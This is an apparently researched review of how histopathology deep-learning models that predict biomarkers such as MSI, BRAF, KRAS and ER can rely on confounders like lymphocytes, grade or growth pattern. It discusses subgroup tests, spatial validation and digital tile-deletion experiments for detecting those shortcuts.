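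Two years earlier, Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) were much more optimistic in *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*. They trained 12,093 models, three for each of 4,031 biomarkers, across 32 cancer types, and concluded that prediction is feasible for most of the biomarkers. Half the models had an AUROC of at least 0.644, a quarter reached 0.719, and the top 5% exceeded 0.834. Performance hardly depended on the share of tumour cells in the sample, the number of patients or how common the biomarker was, which they took as a sign that the biomarkers are to some degree inherently predictable from tissue.

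The two studies are compatible, because "feasible" here means only that slides and labels are associated, which a confounder can cause. The hypothetical MSI detector, with an AUROC of 0.68 for *BRAF*, would rank in the upper half of the 12,093 models. None of the three checks would expose it, since none concerns linked mutations or grade. The models' developers also had a commercial interest. In Springer Nature Communities' *Unlocking the Power of Deep Learning for Multi-Omic Molecular Profiling*, their company, Panakeia Technologies, advertises molecular analysis from slides as much faster and cheaper than the alternatives. But the field does not divide neatly into enthusiasts and sceptics, since Jakob Kather co-authored the study of the 12,093 models and both colorectal studies that found the dependence on MSI.

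*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that mutation predictions in breast cancer were largely as good within subtype-related groups as overall. The slide score also remained informative after the developers adjusted for clinical features, tissue features and the tumour's overall burden of genetic changes. This suggests that the model does more than recognise subtypes. However, the developers evaluated the model themselves and adjusted only for the confounders they chose.

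### Choosing a baseline

A baseline and a classifier can have the same AUROC but use different information. Grade and an image score, for example, could each rank 75% of pairs correctly but make mistakes on different patients. Testing whether grade and the image score together perform better than grade alone is more informative than comparing their AUROCs.

Niehues and colleagues trained a model on only four facts: the patient's age and sex, whether the tumour was in the colon or rectum, and which side of the bowel it was on. Within QUASAR, its AUROC for *BRAF* was 0.77, against 0.82 for predictions from the slides. On 2,448 patients from DACHS, a German study, predictions from the four facts scored 0.78, those from the slides 0.81, and those from both together 0.85. The slides therefore add some information about *BRAF*, but much less than an AUROC of 0.81 alone suggests. For *PIK3CA*, another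 gene, predictions from the four facts scored 0.59 and those from the slides 0.57.

A lymphocyte count is the natural baseline for testing whether a classifier does more than count immune cells. *Predicting Response to Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Melanoma* (Banaszek, Bąk and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2021 study in which Hu and co-workers predicted whether melanoma patients would respond to immunotherapy. Their image model had an AUROC of 0.778 on 54 test patients, while their automated lymphocyte score had an AUROC of 0.58.

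The model does seem to use something besides lymphocytes, but the baseline may have been weak, which would make the model look more sophisticated than it is. The baseline classified whole tiles as containing infiltrating lymphocytes or not, so it recorded little about how many there were or where they lay. Finer measurements did better in other melanoma studies. Wong and co-workers measured CD8, a marker of the T cells that kill tumour cells, and reported AUROCs above 0.75 in 94 patients. Banaszek and colleagues therefore warn against reading the 0.58 as evidence that lymphocytes predict poorly.

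For MSI, the image models did better in this comparison. The three-step grade for lymphocytes on the cancer cells gave an AUROC of 0.78 in the data of Haruki and colleagues, compared with 0.94 for the MSI classifier in QUASAR. The gap is large, but it is only a rough indication because the patients were different.

### Small subgroups

Dividing patients into groups leaves fewer in each, and chance then has more influence on the AUROC. For an uninformative model without tied scores, the standard error of the AUROC is

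√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)],

where m is the number of tumours with the biomarker and n the number without it. The 150 invented tumours with MSI include 60 with a *BRAF* mutation and 90 without. An uninformative model would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 on them 95% of the time. In a test set a tenth of that size, with 6 mutated and 9 unmutated tumours, the range would be 0.19 to 0.81.

Adding more unmutated tumours soon stops making the AUROC more precise. As their number, n, grows, the standard error approaches 1/√(12m), so precision is limited by m, the number of mutated tumours. In the test data of Gustav and colleagues, the patients without MSI included 39 with a *BRAF* mutation, 20 with an *RNF43* mutation and just 3 with a *BMPR2* mutation. With 39 mutated tumours, an AUROC of 0.60 would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 20, it would be well within the range of chance, and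 with 3, the test is almost useless.

A developer can therefore mistake noise for a shortcut. They can just as easily miss a real shortcut, because a very wide confidence interval around a subgroup AUROC may include the overall value and look reassuring. The useful quantity is the difference between the AUROCs, with its own confidence interval.

### When the subgroup removes real signal

Even in a huge dataset, a classifier's performance can drop within subgroups for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut. Lymphocyte density is partly an effect of MSI, so dividing patients by it removes evidence that a good MSI classifier should use. The invented lymphocyte rule from earlier had an AUROC of 0.775 for MSI, but would have 0.50 among lymphocyte-rich tumours alone. The MSI detector tested on *BRAF* also had 0.50 within subgroups, although it relied on a feature that tends to occur with its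 target rather than an effect of its target.

The lost signal could be large. Bilal and co-workers sorted cells on colorectal slides into five types and found that infiltrating lymphocytes had the strongest association with MSI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging*.

The choice of subgroup depends on the causal relations between the traits. Tumour mutational burden is a poor choice for testing an MSI classifier, because MSI itself produces many mutations. Grade is harder to judge. If MSI partly causes poor differentiation, some of the drop in performance within grades comes from removing a real effect of MSI. If both have a common cause, the drop reveals a confounder. The declines that Dawood and colleagues found within grades could have either explanation, at least where the biomarker could plausibly affect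 how the tumour grows.

Gustav and colleagues make a similar objection about *BRAF*. They regard the appearance associated with MSI as an "integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", the result of several alterations that develop together. This view has some biological support. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026) describe a pathway to colorectal cancer in which methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, silences many genes, including the repair gene *MLH1*. They write that *BRAF* status is often predictable through the appearance of MSI or of this widespread methylation. If *BRAF* mutations help to start this process, MSI would be partly their effect.

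The objection affects the cue's name more than how to handle it. In the invented group, 68 of the 128 patients with a *BRAF* mutation do not have MSI, and a model that relies on the shared appearance misses them whatever the cue is called. A subgroup test identifies those patients, even when the reason the two alterations look alike remains unclear.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

Stratification works only for traits that someone has thought of and measured. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca raise this objection in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) and propose an alternative called DECAT.

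DECAT compares two kinds of measurement from the same tumours, such as slides and RNA levels, which show how active each gene is. It uses the feature vectors of already trained models to classify the signal behind each prediction as shared by both measurements, specific to one of them, spurious, or absent. If the evidence is too weak, it returns "indeterminate".

DECAT tests for spurious signal by checking whether the signal is unstable when the mix of patients changes. A simple linear classifier finds the direction in the feature vectors that best predicts the label. DECAT then measures how far two groups of patients differ along that direction. It repeats the measurement after randomly reassigning patients to the groups, to see how large a difference chance would produce. If the real difference is larger, DECAT flags the signal as spurious. Users do not need to name the confounder, but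 the two groups must differ in it. Steiner and colleagues arrange this by drawing part of one group from patients with extreme values of the label or of the model's score.

The researchers tested DECAT on 8,979 patients with 32 cancer types. Cancer type is a confounder here because a model can predict many mutations fairly well just by recognising the organ. Without using cancer type, DECAT flagged predictions of mutational burden, *TP53* mutations and age. The researchers then checked the result by stratifying patients by cancer type. Within cancer types, the AUROC was lower by 0.24 for mutational burden, 0.08 for age and 0.06 for *TP53*. Across 16 genes and five pathology foundation models, the predictions that DECAT flagged most often tended to have the largest drops in AUROC within cancer types, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

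This is encouraging, although cancer type is an obvious confounder that any careful developer would have checked. Different hospitals also supplied different cancer types, so part of the effect may come from the hospital. Steiner and colleagues report a harder case in breast cancer alone, where DECAT flagged *TP53*, *CDH1* and oestrogen receptor status in up to 68% of random splits of the patients.

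DECAT is weakest when the spurious signal comes from a proxy, a feature that stands in for the real cause, which is the kind of problem that stroma and lymphocytes pose. In simulations, it correctly identified only 5% to 20% of these cases. It also detects a confounder only if it varies between the two groups. When the simulated groups differed in an unrelated way, DECAT found 4% to 5% of direct confounding. It does not identify the trait responsible for a flag, so the developer still has to look for it. Steiner and colleagues present DECAT as a complement to stratification, and it seems most useful for detecting problems when the obvious subgroups look fine.

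### Balancing the training data

If a model relies on MSI to predict *BRAF*, an obvious remedy is to remove the association between them from the training data. In the invented group, this would mean drawing 60 tumours from each of the four cells of the table. Half of the tumours with MSI and half of those without MSI would then have a *BRAF* mutation. MSI status would no longer help to predict *BRAF*, so the MSI detector would have an AUROC of 0.50 on the training data.

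Balancing the label alone does not achieve this. Gustav and colleagues gave rare mutations more weight in training so that they would still influence the model. In the invented group, this weighting would make the 128 mutated tumours count as much in total as the 872 unmutated ones. But 47% of the mutated tumours and 10% of the unmutated ones would still have MSI, and the MSI detector would still score 0.68.

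Full balancing discards 760 of the 1,000 tumours. A developer can keep them all by weighting the four cells equally instead, but then each mutated tumour without MSI counts 11.5 times as much as an unmutated one, and the result depends heavily on those 68 patients. Balancing for grade and side of the bowel as well would produce 16 cells. The 128 mutated tumours would be split among eight of them, and some might be empty.

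Balancing the training set has the same limits as the subgroup test. Developers cannot balance a trait that they have not recorded, and balancing lymphocytes in the training set of an MSI model would make the model rely less on a real effect of MSI. The balanced model's probabilities will also be too high and need recalibrating, because half of its training tumours had a mutation, compared with 13% in the hospital.

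MSI status helps predict *BRAF* mutation in a hospital where 40% of tumours with MSI have the mutation and 8% of the others do. If the laboratory has already measured MSI, a doctor can combine that result with the score of a balanced model. This uses the same association explicitly, with a measured MSI status instead of one guessed from the slide.

### Triage or replacement

Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models are not suitable replacements for molecular tests but can, with caution, help decide which patients to test. Popa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for colorectal cancer, based on 30 studies.

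Using a model to replace the laboratory test has very different consequences from using it to choose which tumours to test. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of MSI detection from slides with a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.86. Among 1,000 tumours, 150 of them with MSI, a model with these figures would find 135, miss 15 and wrongly call 119 others positive. If it replaced the laboratory test, 134 patients would get the wrong result. If it were used for triage, the 254 tumours it called positive would go to the laboratory, where the test would correct the 119 false positives, but the 15 missed tumours would not be tested.

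A shortcut influences which patients a classifier misses. A model that relies on lymphocytes, for example, will keep missing the same lymphocyte-poor tumours, so running it again or on a neighbouring section is unlikely to help.

A hospital should therefore check a model's sensitivity in each subgroup, at the threshold it plans to use, before using the model for triage. Niehues and colleagues chose a threshold for MSI that would have spared about half of the QUASAR patients the laboratory test while missing 9 of the 245 with MSI. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 96.3% in QUASAR but 90.5% in DACHS. The models were particularly poor at recognising MSI in DACHS rectal cancers; the odds of recognising it were 11.7 times higher in QUASAR. A hospital with results like those in DACHS would need a separate sensitivity figure for rectal tumours, and might decide to send all of them for the laboratory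 test.

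## Comparing predictions with molecular measurements from the same spot

Subgroup tests compare patients, so they control only for recorded traits. Comparing different parts of one slide avoids much of this problem, because every part comes from the same patient, hospital and scanner. This comparison requires a separate molecular measurement for each part, which routine tests rarely provide. *Investigating Morphologic Correlates of Driver Gene Mutation Heterogeneity via Deep Learning* (Song, Williamson and Mahmood, 2022) identifies bulk sequencing as the main obstacle to studying differences within tumours, because it loses the location of each mutation.

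### What a slide label leaves open

Suppose a tumour has lost a gene in its left half only. A test on DNA from the whole sample finds the loss, so the slide's label is positive. One classifier responds to a change that the loss causes in the tumour cells. Another responds to high grade, which this tumour has throughout. Both correctly give the slide a high score, but the first gives high scores only to tiles on the left, while the second gives them to tiles on both sides. A stain for the missing protein would show which classifier's tile scores match the location of the loss.

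The comparison is less direct when every tumour cell has the mutation, because every region of the tumour has the same correct label. Researchers have to compare regions from different patients, which brings back some of the differences between patients, but they can still choose the regions so that a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. If tumours with one mutation tend to grow in solid sheets, for example, researchers can cut five solid and five non-solid regions from every tumour. A classifier that detects only solid growth would then have an AUROC of 0.5, while one that detects the mutation in any kind of region would do as well as before.

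### *KRAS* and *EGFR* in laser-cut regions

In *Deceptive Learning in Histopathology*, Shahamatdar and colleagues (2024) tested lung cancer classifiers on small sequenced regions. They collected 221 slides of lung adenocarcinoma from 182 patients and trained five types of network to distinguish tumours with a *KRAS* mutation from those with an *EGFR* mutation. The two mutations rarely occur together and call for different drugs. The researchers then used a laser to cut 216 regions, each about one millimetre in size, from 21 slides, and sequenced each region separately.

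In the study's main comparison, the networks had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70 on whole slides (somewhat better than chance), but only 0.40 to 0.50 on the sequenced regions (no better than chance).

The researchers also used Grad-CAM to highlight the image areas that raised the networks' scores, then measured what share of the highlighted pixels overlapped with tumour nuclei. The average was only 14%.

In the same study, the networks proved sound at detecting tumour in a sample and identifying the organ where a tumour had started, so they could learn from relevant tissue. However, the answers in those tasks have strong visible signs, unlike a *KRAS* mutation.

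### Growth pattern as the shortcut

Lung adenocarcinoma cells may line the existing air sacs (lepidic growth), form glands (acinar growth) or fill the space in sheets (solid growth). Shahamatdar and colleagues found that the networks' predictions tracked solid growth. This pattern correlated with *KRAS* mutations across the slides but not across the sequenced regions, so a network that relied on it would do well only on the slides.

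Pathologists had already described the association in a series of lung adenocarcinomas (Rekhtman, Ang and colleagues, 2013, *KRAS mutations are associated with solid growth pattern and tumor-infiltrating leukocytes*). Solid growth made up at least a fifth of the tumour in 28 of 63 cases with a *KRAS* mutation (44%), 2 of 35 with an *EGFR* mutation (6%) and 21 of 82 with neither (26%).

These counts indicate how far growth pattern alone could take a classifier. Suppose it gives a high score to every tumour with that much solid growth and a low score to every other tumour. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is half of one plus the difference between the two rates:

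AUROC = (1 + 0.44 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.69.

The patients were different, so the match with the networks' 0.67 to 0.70 is only suggestive. Still, a feature that a pathologist can see at low magnification would be enough to explain the slide-level results.

Growth pattern is how the tumour cells themselves are arranged, so this shortcut is not a context cue, and excluding stroma from the slides would not have removed it. The networks may also have used lymphocytes, since Rekhtman and colleagues found that *KRAS* mutations were also associated with infiltrating immune cells in their series, but the test on sequenced regions gives no direct evidence of this.

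### How far the lung result can be trusted

The main weakness is that the 216 regions came from only 21 slides. Regions from one tumour are not independent, because *KRAS* mutations usually extend through the whole tumour and neighbouring regions tend to look alike.

If all 216 regions were independent and evenly split between the two mutations, an uninformative model would score between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of such tests. The drop from about 0.70 would then be clear. If instead all regions of a slide had the same label and nearly the same score, the test would be about as precise as one with 21 independent samples. The range would widen to 0.25 to 0.75, and a result of 0.50 would not be clearly worse than 0.70. The real precision is somewhere between these extremes. Five types of network gave similar results, but this adds only limited support because all five were tested on the same regions.

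The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. These reach statistical significance more easily than two-tailed tests when the difference is in the expected direction.

A sound classifier could also do worse on small regions because they contain less tissue. A round region one millimetre across fits about a dozen tiles of the size El Nahhas and colleagues use, whereas a whole slide can yield thousands. Averaging over thousands of tiles can reveal a faint signal that averaging over a dozen would not. This could explain some of the decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it if the true AUROC on regions is 0.5 or lower.

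The 14% overlap with nuclei could mean that more than half of the highlighted area was tumour cells. A nucleus 10 micrometres wide in a cell 20 micrometres wide covers a quarter of the cell's area in the section. In a solid sheet of such cells, a heatmap that highlighted only tumour cells would therefore have about 25% of its pixels on nuclei. Many of the pixels outside the nuclei could be on the cytoplasm of tumour cells rather than on stroma, especially because the researchers took their training tiles only from tumour areas. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether networks trained on entire slides would rely on more distant tissue.

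*H&E-based Computational Biomarker Enables Universal EGFR Screening for Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2022) offers some evidence in the other direction, from an older *EGFR* classifier. Regions the classifier associated with a mutation contained large nuclei with open chromatin (loosely packed, pale-looking DNA) and prominent nucleoli, while regions it associated with no mutation had dark, evenly stained nuclei. A pathologist saw this difference regardless of growth pattern, so the classifier may have used finer features than solid sheets. But nobody sequenced those regions, and the finding depends on one pathologist's reading of areas the model had selected.

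### Kidney tumours with mixed gene status

A stronger version of the test uses tumours in which the biomarker varies from place to place. In clear cell kidney cancer, the genes *BAP1*, *PBRM1* and *SETD2* are often lost in only part of the tumour. Antibody stains show which part, because the protein disappears along with the working gene.

The data collection *Prediction of Driver Mutation Heterogeneity in Renal Cancer from Histopathology Slides* accompanies a 2022 paper by Acosta and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the status of these three genes region by region from H&E slides. They concluded that the networks could predict how gene status varied within a tumour. The failure on *KRAS* and *EGFR* therefore does not extend to all mutations.

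*MorphoITH*, published in 2025, examines the simpler question of whether regions with and without the same genes look different at all. A pathologist used the antibody stains to mark both kinds of region on 34 slides with mixed status. Using appearance, the method separated the two kinds fully on 58% of the slides, partly on 33%, and not at all on 8%. The separation was strongest for *BAP1*.

Stain quality and the hospital's mix of patients cannot easily explain a difference between two halves of one section. However, the researchers counted any difference in appearance, whether or not it was specific to *BAP1*. The cells that lost the gene may also have acquired other mutations, progressed to a higher grade, or attracted more lymphocytes. A classifier could use any of these changes to separate the regions.

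### Training on regions labelled from receptor stains

Local measurements can also supply the training labels, so that each label refers to a known part of the slide. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) did this for the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2.

They cut three neighbouring sections, each 4 micrometres thick, from each tissue block. A technician stained every section with H&E and scanned it, then washed out the dyes and stained it for ER, PR or HER2. The two images of a section therefore show the same cells. Pathologists viewed them together and outlined areas of invasive cancer as positive or negative. An area counted as positive for ER or PR if at least 1% of it stained, and for HER2 if at least 10% had complete staining around the cell membrane.

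For each biomarker, Gamble and colleagues trained a network to sort square patches into positive cancer, negative cancer and other tissue. They used 1.21 billion patches from 200 patients for training and tuning, and 181 slides from 64 other patients for testing. A second, simpler model turned the patch predictions for each slide into one score. They tested these scores against the receptor results in the original pathology reports for 3,274 slides from 1,249 patients.

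The patch results look excellent, but the comparison behind them is easy to misread. The AUROC measures how well a network ranks positive cancer above everything else, and most of everything else is tissue without invasive cancer. In the ER test set, there were 24.5 million patches of positive cancer, 18.3 million of negative cancer and 101.8 million of other tissue. Suppose a network detected cancer perfectly but knew nothing about ER. It would rank positive cancer above all the other tissue and tie with negative cancer, which gives

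AUROC = (101.8 + 18.3/2) / (101.8 + 18.3) = 0.92.

The same calculation for all three biomarkers gives the third column below.

| Biomarker | Patch AUROC reported | Patch AUROC of a perfect cancer detector that ignores the biomarker | Slide AUROC reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 0.939 | 0.924 | 0.86 |
| PR | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.75 |
| HER2 | 0.808 | 0.886 | 0.60 |

Only the ER figure is higher than such a detector could reach, so the ER network must have distinguished positive from negative cancer to some extent. The PR and HER2 figures alone don't show this, but real networks detect cancer imperfectly, so the PR and HER2 networks may also have made some use of this distinction. Gamble and colleagues give the more relevant comparison, between positive and negative cancer only, in a supplement. They also observed that patch predictions varied within tumours whose staining varied, and were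 uniformly positive in uniformly positive tumours. They illustrate this agreement, which could not be seen from slide labels, with example slides.

The slide scores are a cleaner test of biomarker recognition because every slide contained cancer. They show a useful signal for ER, a weaker one for PR and very little for HER2. Pathologists disagree more often about the HER2 results in the reports, which may explain part of the gap.

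### Which tissue the receptor networks used

Gamble and colleagues examined the patch networks with concept activation vectors. The method starts with at least 100 patches that show a chosen concept, such as infiltrating lymphocytes, and a set of random patches. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their values inside the network, and the direction from the random patches towards the concept patches becomes the concept's vector. The concept's score for a given class is the share of that class's patches for which a small step in this direction would raise the network's prediction for the class.

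Of the six concepts tested, lymphocytes were associated with ER-negative predictions and low grade with ER-positive ones. PR-positive predictions were more strongly associated than PR-negative ones with low grade, desmoplasia (a fibrous reaction in the stroma next to a tumour) and lobular cancer (in which the cells often grow in single file).

In another analysis, software sorted cancer patches into 25 groups by appearance, and five pathologists described the groups without knowing the networks' predictions. Six groups had low scores for all three biomarkers, and three of these combined inflammation with high to intermediate grade and a high proportion of tumour. But some groups with high ER and PR scores were also inflamed, so the networks did not treat all lymphocytes as a sign of negative receptors. Patches rich in mucin mostly received negative ER and PR predictions, although mucinous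 breast cancers are usually positive. The researchers suspect that the training set had too few mucinous cancers.

Pathologists also reviewed maps of the pixels that most affected each prediction, and the maps consistently highlighted tumour cells. Gamble and colleagues say in one part of the paper that the reviewed patches were chosen manually and in another that they were selected randomly, so it is unclear how representative they were. Either way, the maps are compatible with the lymphocyte association, because a network can respond mainly to tumour cells and still shift its prediction when lymphocytes surround them.

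Region labels did not prevent this because the patches were large. Each was 1,024 micrometres wide, about as wide as a laser-cut region in the lung study, and could contain tumour, fat, stroma and thousands of lymphocytes. If ER-negative tumours in the training set tended to be inflamed, the lymphocytes in their patches predicted the local label just as they would have predicted a slide label.

### Gene activity measured across the tissue

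Antibody stains usually show one protein at a time, while spatial transcriptomics measures the activity of many genes across a tissue section by recording where their RNA copies lie. One version, Xenium, locates individual RNA molecules from a chosen panel of genes in a section that can also be stained with H&E. Because different cell types activate different genes, the result can show where B cells, T cells or tumour cells are.

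*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses such maps to test the encoders on which developers build biomarker classifiers. The benchmark, BioScore, covers 27 sections from 13 organs, divided into 112,056 patches about 120 micrometres wide. For 52 cell identities, each defined by a few marker genes, it tests whether some part of an encoder's output is active where that identity is present and inactive elsewhere.

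The numbers in an encoder's feature vector usually each respond to several things at once. Vilars and colleagues therefore first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. This training uses images only. They cluster the features into 3,000 groups and compare the activity of each group with the gene map of each identity. The quality of group g as a match for identity s is

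Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s),

where ρ is the correlation between the group's activity and the identity's map. U is a penalty for also following other cell types.

The penalty matters because cell types often occupy the same places. Suppose the maps of T cells and B cells have a correlation of 0.6, and a feature group has a correlation of 0.5 with T cells. If the group followed only T cells, plus random noise, its correlation with B cells should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the actual correlation is 0.45, the excess of 0.15 suggests that the group responds to B cells too. If there were no other identities, U would be 0.15 and Q would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. With several identities, U is the square root of the average squared excess, where the excess counts as zero if the correlation is below the expected value. The penalty increased the number of different groups among the best matches for the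 52 identities from 34–43 to 46–51, depending on the encoder.

The eight pathology encoders scored 0.299 to 0.371 overall, compared with 0.214 to 0.232 for three encoders trained on everyday images. But the advantage was small for immune cells. Virchow, which scored highest overall, averaged 0.23 on immune identities and 0.40 on the others. Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to dominate the vector of a whole patch.

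T cells and B cells were an exception, because both families of encoder had feature groups that matched their locations fairly well, and the pathology encoders were hardly better. The researchers also trained a simple model to predict each gene map from the full feature vectors, and tested it on sections it had not seen. For T cells, the correlation between predicted and measured maps was 0.83 to 0.90 with pathology encoders and 0.74 to 0.76 with the others. An encoder never trained on tissue can therefore provide most of the information needed to find areas rich in T cells. A biomarker classifier could easily use lymphocytes if they improved its accuracy.

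Stroma is harder to assess with this benchmark because none of the gene panels included the main markers of fibroblasts. BioScore covers some vessel-associated and muscle cells, but it cannot measure how well an encoder represents ordinary connective tissue.

BioScore also measures what information an encoder's features contain, whereas a shortcut depends on which of that information the classifier trained on them uses. If an encoder represents both tumour cells and lymphocytes well, a classifier trained on its features could rely on either.

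Other researchers use spatial measurements to improve the encoder. *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model* (2026) introduces STAMP, which aligns image features with local gene activity. For *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.828 on internal data and from 0.801 to 0.819 on external data. The scores for tumours with and without a *KRAS* mutation overlapped more. These are again slide-level results, so they do not show whether STAMP relies less on growth pattern than the networks of Shahamatdar and colleagues did.

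### When tumour and immune cells share a tile

Agreement with a local measurement rules out explanations that apply equally to the whole slide, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the scanner. A cue that varies across the slide along with the biomarker could still produce the same agreement.

Suppose half of a tumour has lost a gene, and researchers have measured the gene's status in 100 tiles, 50 from each half. Lymphocytes are dense in 45 of the tiles with the loss and 5 of those without it. A classifier that only detects dense lymphocytes would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90 against the local measurements. Its map would closely match the stain for the missing protein, even though it detects no feature of the tumour cells.

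The ten exceptional tiles are the informative ones because the lymphocyte detector gets all of them wrong, while a classifier that recognises the altered tumour cells would get most of them right. Researchers who report local agreement should therefore also report it separately for tiles with many and with few lymphocytes. The lymphocyte detector's AUROC would be 0.5 in both groups. A classifier that scores above 0.5 in both groups might still be using lymphocytes as an additional cue, so the size of the drop from its AUROC across all tiles also matters.

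Finer measurement helps only partly. Xenium can distinguish a tumour cell from the lymphocyte touching it, and Vilars and colleagues describe another benchmark, CellPath-Bench, that tests encoders at the positions of individual nuclei. But if a tile contains both cell types, even a precise map shows only which cells the classifier could have used, not which ones affected its output. Gene activity is also only indirect evidence of a mutation, because a cell can activate or silence a gene without changing its DNA.

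MSI is especially difficult to test this way. Failed mismatch repair usually affects the whole tumour, so few slides contain tumour regions both with and without it. The lymphocytes most closely associated with MSI also appear in the same tiles as the cancer cells, so researchers have to change the image to find out how much each contributes to the score.

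## Removing, isolating and transplanting tissue in digital slides

Software can remove the lymphocytes from a scan of a patient's tumour and leave everything else in place, which nobody can do in the tumour itself. A classifier that pools tiles accepts any number of them in any order, so a researcher can remove a tissue type by deleting its tiles from the slide's table of feature vectors and repeating the pooling and output steps. The researcher does not have to rerun the encoder or paint over gaps, and every remaining tile shows real tissue. Jakub Kaczmarzyk, Joel Saltz and Peter Koo built a toolkit called HIPPO around this idea and described it in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*.

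### Deleting, keeping and inserting tiles

Let T be all the tiles of a slide, R the tiles that contain the tissue in question, and f the model's output. The experiment has four steps.

1. Mark R by hand or with software that recognises the tissue.
2. Delete R and compute f(T without R). If the output falls, the tissue was necessary for the original output, at least in part.
3. Keep only R and compute f(R). If the output stays where it was, the tissue is sufficient.
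4. Add R to the tiles T′ of another patient's slide and compute f(T′ with R). If the prediction flips, the tissue is sufficient even among someone else's tissue. Averaging over many recipients shows how reliably it has this effect.

Deleting a tissue from a slide and keeping only that tissue can give results that seem to conflict. Suppose a slide has one tumour tile and one lymphocyte tile with equal attention, each tile scores +2, and the constant is −1. The slide score is +1, and it stays +1 if either tile is removed. The model uses both tissues, but neither is necessary because the other is sufficient on its own. A researcher who only deleted the lymphocytes would wrongly conclude that the model ignores them.

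### Tissue around a metastasis

Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo first tested HIPPO on detecting breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, a task with a known answer. Pathologists had outlined the tumour in all 49 positive test slides, and the other 80 were normal. The researchers trained attention-pooling models with several encoders and kept the best model for each encoder.

The model built on the encoder UNI had a perfect balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the original slides. After the researchers deleted every tile that touched a tumour outline, it still classified 13 of the 49 slides as positive, including 9 of the 22 with large metastases. They then deleted progressively wider rims around the tumour, and the model still classified 6 slides as positive when the rim reached 1,024 micrometres. The model had evidently been using tissue near the tumour as well as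 the tumour itself.

The researchers confirmed this by cutting rings of tissue from the positive slides and adding them to the normal slides. The rings began 256 micrometres outside the outline, so a slightly inaccurate outline could not explain the result. Rings 1,024 micrometres wide from 7 of the 49 positive slides made the UNI model classify normal slides as positive on average. Rings from 5 slides did so for a model built on another encoder, Phikon. Tissue next to a metastasis may really change, but a pathologist would not diagnose cancer from it.

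A model can also pass the deletion test because it detects tumours poorly. The RetCCL-based model classified 88% of the tumour-free slides as negative, which looks better than UNI's result, but it had already missed at least 18 of the 49 tumours.

The tests of sufficiency gave the following detection rates.

| Encoder | Only tumour kept | Whole tumour added to normal slides | One tumour tile added to normal slides |
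|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 98% | 98% | 59% |
| Phikon | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| CTransPath | 96% | 90% | 65% |
| Virchow2 | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| REMEDIS | 92% | 86% | 100% |
| RetCCL | 82% | 63% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the weakest model did perfectly in the last column and the strongest did worst. However, all 80 slides received the same tile, so the result may reflect that tile more than small tumours in general. The new tile also shares the total attention weight with all the others in its slide, and the slides had 10,250 tiles on average. If the others all have the same raw attention value, the new tile needs a value about 9.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 10,250) to get half of the total weight.

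Surrounding tissue can also make a model miss a tumour. Five of the six models found more of the small metastases after the researchers removed the other tissue. In one slide where the CTransPath model had missed the tumour, the attention map was brightest over fat. To test whether the fat had caused the error, the researchers deleted it, and the model then found the tumour. Adding the same fat to other slides made the models each miss between one and five tumours they had previously found.

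The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding a blue square, like a pen mark, to every normal slide. A model trained on these slides had perfect accuracy, and its attention map still highlighted the metastases, but deleting the metastases did not change its output. The model predicted cancer when the blue square was absent. Deleting parts of a positive slide cannot reveal this cue directly, because the slide has no square to delete. A search through the tiles of positive slides found only small effects spread over the whole slide. This pattern is a warning sign, but identifying the square would require adding it to a positive slide or removing it from a normal one.

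### Lymphocytes in survival models

To study lymphocytes, Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo used models that predict survival in breast cancer and melanoma. The models had concordance indices of 0.667 for breast cancer and 0.557 for melanoma. This index is similar to the AUROC but applies to survival times, and 0.5 again means chance performance, so the melanoma model was weak.

The researchers classed a tile as lymphocyte-rich if software counted more than 20 cells in it, including more than 10 immune cells and more than 5 tumour cells. They deleted these tiles from the quarter of slides with the lowest predicted risk and added them to the quarter with the highest.

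| Edit | Breast cancer, predicted risk (0 to 1) | Melanoma, predicted risk (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphocyte-rich tiles deleted from low-risk slides | 0.002 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.126 |
| Lymphocyte-rich tiles added to high-risk slides | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.25 |

The deletions raised risk by 179% and 98%, but the absolute changes were tiny and the slides remained far from high risk. The additions had a large effect. Lymphocytes are an established good sign in both cancers, so the researchers take this as confirmation that the models learned known biology.

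That is probably right, but by definition every transplanted tile also contained tumour cells. These cells came from patients with a low predicted risk, so they could have caused some of the drop. Transplanting lymphocyte-free tumour tiles from the same donors would show how much.

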